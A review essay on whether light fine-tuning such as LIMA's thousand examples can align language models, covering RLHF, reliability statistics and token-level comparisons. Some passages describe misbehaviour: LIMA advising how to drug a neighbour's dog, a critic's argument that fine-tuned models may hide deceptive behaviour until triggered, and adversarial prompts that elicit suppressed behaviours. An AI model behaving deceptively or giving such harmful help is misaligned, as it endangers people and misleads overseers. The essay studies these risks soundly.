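# Whether superficial fine-tuning can make language models aligned, and what it implies for human feedback

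## What is superficial fine-tuning, and what counts as aligned?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers make assistants such as ChatGPT from these networks in stages. The first stage is pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to improve its predictions of the next token across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning, a much smaller round of further training, then turns the base model into something that answers questions and declines some requests.

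Superficial fine-tuning mostly teaches a model the style, format or opening words of an answer, however much data it uses. Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether fine-tuning language models is superficial in general and, if so, whether developers could do it cheaply, with a few good examples instead of large-scale human feedback. The argument is hard to follow, partly because researchers use both "superficial" and "aligned" in several ways.

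### How a base model becomes an assistant

A base model continues text, so if given a question about the capital of France, it may well go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models responded to an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. Both gave the right name, George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, treated the text as a question and added only Bush's years in office.

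The standard recipe for getting from one to the other dates from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, from the base model GPT-3. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. The model is still trained to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but every text is now a request followed by a good answer, and developers usually count only the errors in predicting the answer.

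Next come the comparisons. Contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt with an answer and outputs a single number. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers an answer with score r₁ to an answer with score r₂ is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance of winning, a one-point lead means 73 percent, and a two-point lead means 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages fit the choices people made.

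In the last step, the language model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts that have no human-supplied answers or rankings. The reward model scores these answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning are together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its effect was large enough that the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

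SFT trains a model to copy one answer token by token, while RLHF grades whole answers the model wrote, so it can also make bad answers less likely. Developers have since added more stages, notably reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answers instead of a human rater.

### The hypothesis, and four claims that travel with it

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. A base model can imitate the encyclopedia entries, exam papers, forum arguments and patient explanations found on the web, and on this view fine-tuning teaches it which of these styles to use. Zhou and colleagues inferred that if alignment is largely a matter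 of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model "sufficiently". They tested this with a thousand examples and no RLHF, and people liked many of the answers. However, they never defined "sufficiently", and much of the claim depends on what it means.

The slogan that alignment is superficial now tends to carry four claims at once:

1. A model's abilities come almost entirely from pretraining.
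2. A few examples are enough to make it behave like an assistant.
3. The behaviour that results is reliable.
4. Developers can therefore cut back on human feedback.

Someone can accept that abilities come from pretraining and still reject the rest of the hypothesis. Lambert, for example, thinks the base model determines most of what a finished model can become, but calls the hypothesis wrong. Lambert argues that a few thousand examples can raise a model's scores on chat benchmarks without improving harder abilities.

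The gap between the claim about abilities and the claim about reliability is wider still. If pretraining supplies everything, a model that has read the web has also learned how to insult and deceive people, and how to explain things its developer would rather it did not. Fine-tuning that only selects a format makes these behaviours less likely to appear but does not remove them. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its formal framework, that if a model has any chance above zero of showing a behaviour, there are prompts that trigger it, with a probability that grows with the length of the prompt. Training that weakens a behaviour without removing it is therefore unsafe against someone who can choose the prompt. The proof does not establish how hard such prompts are to find for a real model, but it does show that light fine-tuning won't necessarily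 make a model safe just because the model learned everything in pretraining. If anything, the more a model learns in pretraining, the more fine-tuning has to suppress.

The argument that models need less human feedback because a few examples are enough also depends on further assumptions. One is that feedback served only to produce assistant-like behaviour. But people who compare answers also penalise what a model should avoid, such as an invented fact or a helpful reply to a request it should have refused, and a set of good answers never shows the model its own mistakes. Another assumption is that the examples themselves involve no human judgement, but LIMA's researchers wrote some of the answers themselves and chose others partly by forum readers' votes. Someone also still has to check whether a model fine-tuned on few examples behaves well, which can take many more than a thousand judgements.

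However, the conclusion about feedback could be right for reasons unrelated to small datasets. If AI models can grade answers as well as people can, developers may be able to do without many human raters, even if a thousand examples are far too few.

### Good on average, or good whoever is asking

Ouyang and colleagues counted a model as aligned when it acts in accordance with the user's intention, including both explicit instructions and unstated wishes, such as wanting the truth. They measured this mainly by having contractors rate answers to prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. They acknowledged that the result fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" in general. Zhou and colleagues use "alignment" more loosely, as a name for instruction tuning and RLHF themselves. Vergara-Browne,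 Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, avoid the word and write that a model is "adapted" to a task, to prevent confusion with AI safety.

AI safety requires more than a good average over ordinary prompts. Reliable alignment means that the intended behaviour also holds for hostile inputs, in unfamiliar situations and after further training. The two standards differ most sharply in who picks the prompts. When typical users pick them, failures are diluted among many good answers, but safety against an attacker depends on the worst prompt the attacker can find. LIMA gave safe answers to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, which might be acceptable as an average but would not stop someone willing to try a few more times.

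Averages can mislead even when nobody is attacking the model. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on tasks that involve using software tools, with no deliberate attacks. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures is consistency, which for a single task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and never solves the others has a consistency of 1, while an agent that solves every task 80 percent of the time has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety violations out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent should not score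 well. For comparison, they cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

How fast small failure rates add up is a matter of arithmetic. Take a model that fails on 1 percent of attempts, each independent of the others. It gets through 100 attempts without a failure with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. Over 1,000 attempts that chance passes 99.99 percent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula for n prompts that each have their own failure probability:

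1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The separate probabilities matter because an average failure rate of 1 percent can describe quite different models. One model might fail 1 percent of the time on every prompt, while another might always fail on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest. Ordinary users would hardly notice the difference, but an attacker would much prefer the second model, because anybody can copy and reuse a prompt that always makes it fail.

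Test sets also typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues point out, while deployed models handle billions a day. At one billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100,000 failures daily.

Showing that a model is even that good takes a lot of testing. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below p needs this probability to be no more than 5 percent. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which for small p is close to 3/p. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the numbers:

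| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Kaur works at a security company's research lab, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 items, so a perfect score on it rules out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 700. A perfect score on 30 prompts, the size of LIMA's safety test, would still be compatible with a failure rate of 9 percent.

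These figures are also a best case, because they assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others. Kaur estimates that with 25 variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, a test set provides only as much information as an independent set about 29 percent of its size. The required number of trials then rises from 30,000 to about 100,000.

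The other assumption is that the test inputs resemble the inputs the model will meet in use, but attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to test. Thirty thousand clean answers to ordinary prompts would be good evidence of a low average failure rate but almost no evidence that the model meets the stricter standard. Attacks by skilled people working for the developer provide better evidence about that standard. Suppose a campaign of attacks would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable go up ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence when distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one half as large. However, Kaur made up the 90 and 10 percent figures for illustration, and testers rarely publish the real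 percentages for their methods.

### What "superficial" can mean

Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that the superficial alignment hypothesis has never had a precise definition and that its supporters cite different evidence for it. Some point out that fine-tuning takes few examples. Others point out that it needs to change few of a model's weights. With LoRA, a popular method, developers train only a small set of added weights, less than 1 percent of the total. Still others show that a well-designed prompt can get a base model to follow instructions without changing any weights.

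Fine-tuning can also be superficial in the sense closest to LIMA's own wording, that it mainly affects how answers sound. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that the changes are mostly in the first tokens of an answer and in tokens that mark its style. Safety training that acts mainly on those first tokens is called shallow safety alignment.

"Superficial" fine-tuning may mean fine-tuning that uses little data, makes a small change to the model, or changes only its style or opening words. Fine-tuning can be superficial in one of these senses but not another. Training on a million examples of polite phrasing would use a lot of data to change only the model's style. A few dozen examples might teach a model to recommend one company's products, which would change the substance of its advice.

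The amount of data used in fine-tuning affects its cost, and so whether developers can skip the expensive parts of human feedback. The size of the change to the model is evidence about where its abilities came from, since a skill that appears after a tiny adjustment was probably there already. Reliability depends more on whether the training changed anything beyond the manner of the answer. A model that has learned to open with an apology whenever a request looks dangerous will pass many tests, but it may have learned nothing about dangerous requests that look harmless, or about how to continue an answer that began without an apology.

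## How good was a model tuned on a thousand examples?

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis and trained LIMA (short for "Less Is More for Alignment") to test it. LIMA is LLaMA 65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, after supervised fine-tuning on exactly 1,000 examples, without RLHF. Raters preferred LIMA to a model with 52 times as many fine-tuning examples, but it did not reach GPT-4's level, despite news coverage such as The Decoder's *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level*.

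### The thousand examples

Most of the examples came from the web. The researchers took 400 question-and-answer pairs from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum for writers. They added 50 items from a collection of standard language tasks and wrote the other 200 prompts and answers themselves. The set totals about 750,000 tokens, or a little over half a million words.

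Zhou and colleagues filtered heavily to get a thousand examples. They kept only high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange and the top answer to each. They removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers that used "I" or "my", and answers that mentioned other answers. When writing their own answers, they used a uniform tone and usually acknowledged the question before answering it. They wanted the prompts to vary as much as possible but the answers to all sound like the same helpful assistant.

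The researchers also used human judgement to choose the final version of LIMA, reading its answers to 50 development prompts. Developers often decide when to stop training by checking how well a model predicts example answers it has not seen, but LIMA's answers kept improving while this score got worse.

### What the raters preferred

The main test used 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 that a second group of the researchers wrote. The two groups were supposed to work separately, but according to the paper there was "significant contact" between them. For each prompt, a crowd worker saw LIMA's answer beside another model's and chose the better one or marked neither as significantly better.

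There were five rivals. Alpaca 65B was the same LLaMA base model after fine-tuning on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model with RLHF in its training. The others were Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4, all as they stood in April 2023. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, lists the wins and losses, from which the ties follow:

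| Rival | LIMA better | Neither clearly better | Rival better | LIMA equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% |

The figures in the paper's abstract come from the last column. By the same measure, GPT-4 equaled or beat LIMA 82 percent of the time.

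The comparison with Alpaca is the cleanest because both models started from LLaMA 65B and differed only in fine-tuning. LIMA, tuned on a thousand selected examples, beat Alpaca, tuned on 52,000 machine-written ones, by two to one. The other rivals had different base models, so those comparisons mix the effects of fine-tuning and pretraining. GPT-4 may have beaten LIMA because it had a better base model, and LIMA may have beaten DaVinci003 for the same reason. The study can't show what RLHF adds, because the researchers did not apply it to LLaMA 65B and compare the result with LIMA.

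Of these results, the lead over DaVinci003 bears most directly on RLHF, but the evidence for it is rather weak. With one judgement per prompt, 44 percent against 35 percent means 132 wins to 105. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that wide about 8 percent of the time by chance.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge and got similar results. GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19 percent of the time. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, it agreed with crowd workers 78 percent of the time, with half credit when only one of the two called a tie. Crowd workers agreed with each other 82 percent of the time.

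The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 25 as excellent and another 19 as meeting the request, while 6 failed. Of the 50 prompts, 43 resembled some training example in format. To test LIMA on unfamiliar requests, they added 13 more to the other seven, and 4 of the 20 answers failed. They took this as a sign that LIMA generalises well. It may be, but 4 failures in 20 are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 8 to 42 percent.

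### More examples, or better ones?

To learn which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion weights, on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, which cover many topics, gave significantly higher scores than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised scores by half a point. Scores stayed flat when the number of Stack Exchange answers grew sixteenfold.

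The grading instructions make the flat scores less surprising. ChatGPT was told to give a 6 only to answers that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and no grade depended on whether the information was true. The extra data also came from the same forums, so it added little variety. The experiment is decent evidence that a model quickly learns a helpful layout, but it doesn't show whether more data would have made the answers more accurate.

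It is also unclear whether careful curation made LIMA's examples work. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Long Is More for Alignment*, picked the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. Models trained on these beat models trained on LIMA's data, according to two AI judges. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared LIMA's thousand examples with the thousand longest from Alpaca's data under 16 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Which dataset looked better depended on the settings. At the best settings they tried, the long Alpaca answers were arguably ahead.

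Moon and colleagues also note that most studies of such small datasets make three passes through the data, although fifteen worked much better in their tests. Many published comparisons of which thousand examples are best may therefore reflect undertrained models. If anything, these findings support the idea that a thousand examples can be enough, since picking the longest answers takes much less work than what Zhou and colleagues did.

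The strongest support for the hypothesis in the LIMA paper comes from adding just 30 dialogues to the training data. None of the original 1,000 examples was a multi-turn conversation, and LIMA lost track of the request within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. After the researchers added the dialogues and fine-tuned the base model again, the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. In a similar experiment, six examples of answers with a prescribed structure were enough for LIMA to produce a marketing plan with the required sections, though the data contained no marketing plans.

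The test used only ten conversations, and the people who built the model graded them. But the change is large, and 30 dialogues seem too few to teach a model what a conversation is. LLaMA had presumably learned that in pretraining and needed only a little fine-tuning to use it.

### Thirty sensitive prompts

LIMA's safety training consisted of 13 toxic or malicious prompts, which the researchers answered with a full or partial refusal and an explanation. They then checked LIMA's answers to the 30 test prompts they considered sensitive. It answered 24 of them safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address, for instance, but when a user mentioned a plan to secretly drug a neighbour's noisy dog, it advised on which drug to use. It was more likely to answer unsafely when the user only implied the bad intent.

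Such small samples leave a lot of room for luck. A standard way to measure this is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true rates that fit an observed share p in n trials:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 24 safe answers out of 30, this gives roughly 63 to 90 percent. For 6 out of 10, it gives 31 to 83 percent.

Even at the favourable end of these ranges, LIMA gives unsafe answers to about one sensitive prompt in ten and one malicious prompt in six. At the other end, it gives them to more than a third of sensitive prompts and more than two thirds of malicious ones. The test showed that LIMA was not reliably safe, but it was much too small to distinguish a fairly safe model from a poor one. An attacker who chose harder prompts than the researchers did could also push the rate of safe answers below these ranges.

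The test also doesn't show how much the 13 examples helped, because the researchers did not report results for a version without them. Small amounts of safety data can work under some conditions. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) describes experiments in which fine-tuning models to answer in lists or in verse weakened their existing safety training. A few added safety examples were enough to fully prevent the damage, but only when they were in the same style. LIMA's 13 refusals shared the tone of its other hand-written answers, but its base model had no earlier safety training, so the examples had to teach safe behavior, which is harder than preserving it.

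### The argument on LessWrong

The LessWrong critic called the LIMA paper "straightforwardly misleading", starting with its treatment of ties. A rater who finds neither answer significantly better may still slightly prefer one, but the abstract's figures included all of these cases on LIMA's side. The critic tried to remove the ties by assuming that the strength of raters' preferences follows a bell curve and that raters call a tie when it is close to zero. On this estimate, LIMA would win 29 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 34 percent with Claude, 45 percent with Bard, 54 percent with DaVinci003 and 64 percent with Alpaca. Dropping the ties altogether leaves LIMA with 24 percent against GPT-4. The critic is right about the ties, though the paper's chart showed them separately, so readers who went past the abstract could avoid being misled.

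The critic also objected that the researchers had run no standard benchmarks, such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. One commenter replied that MMLU measures capabilities, which alignment training was unlikely to improve, and the critic agreed that it doesn't test alignment. Another commenter thought human judgement was better than most benchmarks, because benchmark questions leak into training data and many are badly written. The same commenter pointed out that GPT-4 was the best model available, and so a very high standard for comparison.

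On safety, the critic objected that nobody had tried the 30 sensitive prompts on the other models, which would have taken an estimated two to five hours. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether giving safe answers to 80 percent of them was good or bad for a chatbot of early 2023. The researchers had also written most of the test prompts themselves. The critic invoked Schneier's law, a saying in computer security that anyone can design a code that they themselves can't break. The researchers did get unsafe answers from their own model on six of the 30 prompts, so the objection is a reason to think the result overstates LIMA's safety, but not to ignore it.

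A deeper complaint was that the preference test missed the point of RLHF, which the critic said was to make harmful, abusive or false answers less likely, not to win comparisons on a set of test prompts. A chatbot that gave slightly better answers than its rival but abused the user 10 percent of the time would win LIMA's test. The example is good, but the account of RLHF's purpose is one-sided. OpenAI had used people's preferences both to train InstructGPT and to judge it, so winning comparisons was part of that purpose.

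The critic also made a theoretical argument in the post's last section, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*. The writers a base model can imitate include deceptive ones who behave well until something prompts them to stop. An honest writer and a deceptive one are equally likely to produce a small set of good answers, so fine-tuning on those answers cannot remove the deceptive one. The critic thought RLHF could avoid this problem because it makes the model something other than a text predictor.

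A million good answers would also be consistent with a deceptive model that behaved well for long enough, so the argument counts against SFT in general and gives no particular reason to distrust small datasets. RLHF, too, can only penalise bad behaviour that appears on the training prompts.

A commenter made the simpler objection that the hypothesis never promised to "ensure" safe answers. The critic replied that the criticism was aimed at the paper's corollary that a small set of examples could "sufficiently" tune a model, but conceded that the researchers might consider 80 percent sufficient. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the undefined word "sufficiently", not about LIMA. Another commenter noted that "99.7 percent aligned" can mean that a model fails on average about once in 300 answers, or that there is a 99.7 percent chance it will never misbehave whatever anyone asks. The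 commenter found the first terrifying and considered the second very good odds.

### What the benchmarks added

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran the kind of benchmarks the critic had asked for. They fine-tuned MPT-30B, an open base model with 30 billion weights, on either LIMA's data or a set of 56,200 examples. On 34 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading, the LIMA version did better than the base model but worse than the version tuned on more data, especially in reading comprehension. But when GPT-4 compared the two fine-tuned versions' answers to open-ended questions, it picked the LIMA version's 60.7 percent of the time.

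In another of their experiments, a model tuned on a thousand examples drawn at random from the 56,200 did as well on the benchmarks as one tuned on the whole set. The larger dataset therefore helped because it contained the kinds of tasks that the benchmarks test, not because of its size. Fine-tuning on the random thousand together with LIMA's data gave a model that came close to the best on both measures. A small dataset was enough for either measure, but the best choice of examples depended on which one was used.

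In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared many fine-tuning datasets on 19 benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety. They found that a dataset's size and the variety of its prompts predicted the results better than how it was curated. Scores in all three areas rose with more data, most of all in instruction following, but scores from an AI judge did not. Because the datasets also differed in content, this comparison isolates the effect of quantity less well than Jha and colleagues' random samples do.

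Feuer and colleagues also tested what affected the AI judge's scores by altering the answers of the model it had ranked highest. Adding a significant factual error to each answer lowered the model's score by 13 percent. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone, without changing the facts, lowered it by 96 percent, and shortening them as much as possible lowered it by 63 percent. These scores came from an AI rather than people, but its rankings of models correlated fairly closely with those of human voters.

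### Copying ChatGPT

The best evidence on what human raters miss comes from an experiment that appeared in the same month as LIMA. Several teams had fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected ChatGPT answers that people had posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from one sharing site. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of this material, 200 times as much as LIMA's dataset.

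About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated around 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure includes ties, as LIMA's did, but it still surprised the researchers. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings.

Tests with known answers gave quite different results. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts found on Wikipedia, the base model with 13 billion weights got 20 percent right, but only 15 percent after training on the broad collection of ChatGPT's answers. The 7-billion version fell from 17 to 10 percent. ChatGPT scored 31 percent. Accuracy on programming problems and on MMLU did not improve either. A larger base model did help, as did imitation data aimed at the test. Training on some 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions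 and answers in the style of Natural Questions raised the 13-billion version to 27 percent.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13 percent of the time, and the imitation model trained on the most data did so 81 percent of the time. When ChatGPT answered a second time, it used a list again 83 percent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 percent for the base model to 98 percent for the imitation model, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, an imitation model was completely wrong about the difference between two machine learning methods, though its answer had an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, like ChatGPT's.

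Even careful raters could have missed such errors, because spotting them takes expertise or time. The researchers had already removed programming questions because crowd workers couldn't check them reliably. LIMA's crowd workers faced the same difficulty. The good agreement between them doesn't show that their ratings were accurate, since people who all trust a confidently worded list will agree with one another. GPT-4's judgments add little independent evidence, because in Gudibande and colleagues' tests they followed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

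LIMA may still have been more accurate than the imitators. Much of its training data came from upvoted forum answers, and it was not copying a model that knew more than it did. Gudibande and colleagues warn that such copying can train a model to guess. But the LIMA paper doesn't measure factual accuracy.

Raters can judge much more reliably whether a model behaves like an assistant, because they can see whether an answer keeps to the question, covers what the user asked for and is easy to follow. Their preferences are therefore good evidence that a small dataset can produce this behaviour. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) supports this, calling it a recurring finding that small, carefully chosen datasets match or beat large, loosely filtered ones. Gudibande and colleagues also accept that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that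 fine-tuning mostly helps to bring them out.

The imitators also produced less toxic text than the base models did on a standard set of prompts that tend to draw it out, and they became less toxic as they were given more imitation data. By copying ChatGPT's style, they had learned to decline as it does, which saved the researchers from having to collect safety data. This benefit still depended on human feedback, because OpenAI had already used a great deal of it to make ChatGPT behave that way.

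Lower average toxicity also does not show that a model behaves reliably, and rater preferences are even weaker evidence of this. With 300 prompts, a result such as LIMA's 43 percent against GPT-4 has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. A model that gave a dreadful answer to one prompt in every hundred would score at most one point lower as a result, which is well within that margin.

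## Which parts of a model's answers does fine-tuning change?

Comparing a base model with its tuned version one token at a time tests the superficial alignment hypothesis more directly than having raters compare finished answers, because raters have trouble telling a change of style from a change of substance. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made this token comparison for several open models in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They found that the two versions agree on most tokens and differ mainly on stylistic ones, which they took as strong support for the hypothesis. Later measurements mostly match theirs, but a small number of changed tokens is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems.

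### Counting the changed tokens

The tuned model first answers a request, choosing its most probable token at every step. At each position in the answer, the researchers then show the base model the request and everything the tuned model had written up to that point, and record where the base model ranks the tuned model's next token. A position is "unshifted" if the token ranks first, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks fourth or lower.

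Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of base and tuned models on 1,000 prompts. All had 7 billion weights, and one pair's tuned model was trained with RLHF and the other two with SFT only. On average, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7 percent of positions and in the top three at 92.2 percent. Positions where the token fell outside the top three were counted as shifted. The paper puts their share at 5 to 7 percent, slightly less than the 7.8 percent these averages imply.

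The shifted tokens were often words like "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", which set an answer's tone or structure. Words that open refusals or warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot", also shifted often. Tokens that carried facts mostly didn't shift. In one answer, "Chihuahua" and details of the dog's weight and length were mostly at unshifted positions. The base model could complete that answer fluently when given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

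The differences were also largest near the start. One of the measures was KL divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q over the next token is

Σ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v)),

summed over every token v. It is zero when two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. It fell as the answers went on, and soon after the fifth token the average rank of the tuned model's choice was better than fifth.

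### Why few tokens can mean a large change

In this test, the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's answer up to that point. Even where it would have chosen a different token, the next prediction continues from the tuned model's text, so the base model never has to write an answer itself.

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and 12 of its positions, or 6 percent, are shifted. At each of these, the base model gives at least three other tokens as much probability as the tuned model's choice, so that choice can have a probability of at most 25 percent. Even if it got everything else right, the base model would make all 12 choices with a probability of at most

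0.25^12 ≈ 0.00000006,

or about 6 in 100 million. At Lin and colleagues' average rates, the answer would also have about 29 marginal positions, where the probability is at most 50 percent. Including those brings the chance below one in a quadrillion.

A different answer might be just as good, so this doesn't show that the base model would answer badly. It does show that the share of tokens fine-tuning changes doesn't measure how much behaviour it changes. Lin and colleagues' own quality scores also show this. The base model Llama-2-7B nearly always had the tuned model's next token among its top three, but it was still a much worse assistant. With a plain prompt, it averaged 2.90 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 4.47 for the tuned version. On safety, it scored 1.57 against 5.00.

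Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare fine-tuning to improving a chess program. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves, but working out which 5 percent to change, and how, could be very complicated.

Something similar happens when models do mathematics. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied a base model with 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For one version of this training, the next-token probabilities hardly changed at more than 98 percent of positions. The team then had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but let the trained model choose the token wherever the two differed enough. Replacing about 4 percent of tokens, or 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8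 percent to over 25 percent, about what the trained model achieved by itself. Putting 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's solutions wiped out the gain.

Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader. But it is hard to sort tokens into style and substance just by looking at them, because a connecting word can determine which line of reasoning the model follows next. For example, "however" is sometimes polite padding, but it can also start a correction.

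Still, the experiment supports the claim that abilities come from pretraining. Even at the positions that changed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 90 percent of the time. The base model seems to have usually ranked suitable tokens highly but not chosen them reliably.

*ADEPT* (2025) applies the token-shift method to further pretraining on specialist text, which is meant to add knowledge. Even when all of a model's weights were trained this way, only 4.4 to 5.6 percent of tokens shifted, no more than Lin and colleagues found for assistant training. Training meant to teach new material can therefore leave about 95 percent of tokens among the base model's top three, so a low count of shifted tokens can't show that training changed only a model's style.

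Rankings also don't reflect changes in probability. If a token already ranked first and fine-tuning raises its probability from 30 to 95 percent, the position counts as unshifted. But a model that picks each token at random, weighted by probability, as chatbots usually do, would have written something else 70 percent of the time before fine-tuning.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how much tuning narrows a model's choice of next token. It uses a "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens, defined as e^H, where H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, −Σ p ln p, averaged over the answer. A model choosing evenly among B tokens would have a branching factor of B. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, tuning reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

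Tuning reduces the number of plausible openings from 12 to about one. Yang and colleagues produced a similar drop in a base model by giving it a short opening in the tuned model's style. They suggest that tuning steers the model onto predictable paths that already exist in the base model. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis quite well, but the drop is still a large change in what users see.

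### Newer models and other kinds of training

*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats Lin and colleagues' analysis on newer models, comparing SFT with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. After SFT, 78.9 percent of positions were unshifted and 5.5 percent were shifted, close to the 2023 figures. After reinforcement learning, 95.1 percent were unshifted and 0.2 percent were shifted. However, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so these figures describe a later round of training, not the step from base model to assistant.

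Other work also finds that SFT changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) measured this in versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. On a mathematics test, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.372 after SFT and 0.084 after reinforcement learning. On a test of instruction following, which the training did not target, it was 0.283 after SFT and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* found that SFT changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and that it changed them throughout the answer, though most strongly near the start.

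Reinforcement learning changes the fewest tokens, even though it can greatly improve mathematical performance. One explanation is that the model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly makes some of its existing behaviors more frequent. SFT, by contrast, trains the model to copy text that somebody else wrote, including incidental wording that doesn't help with the task.

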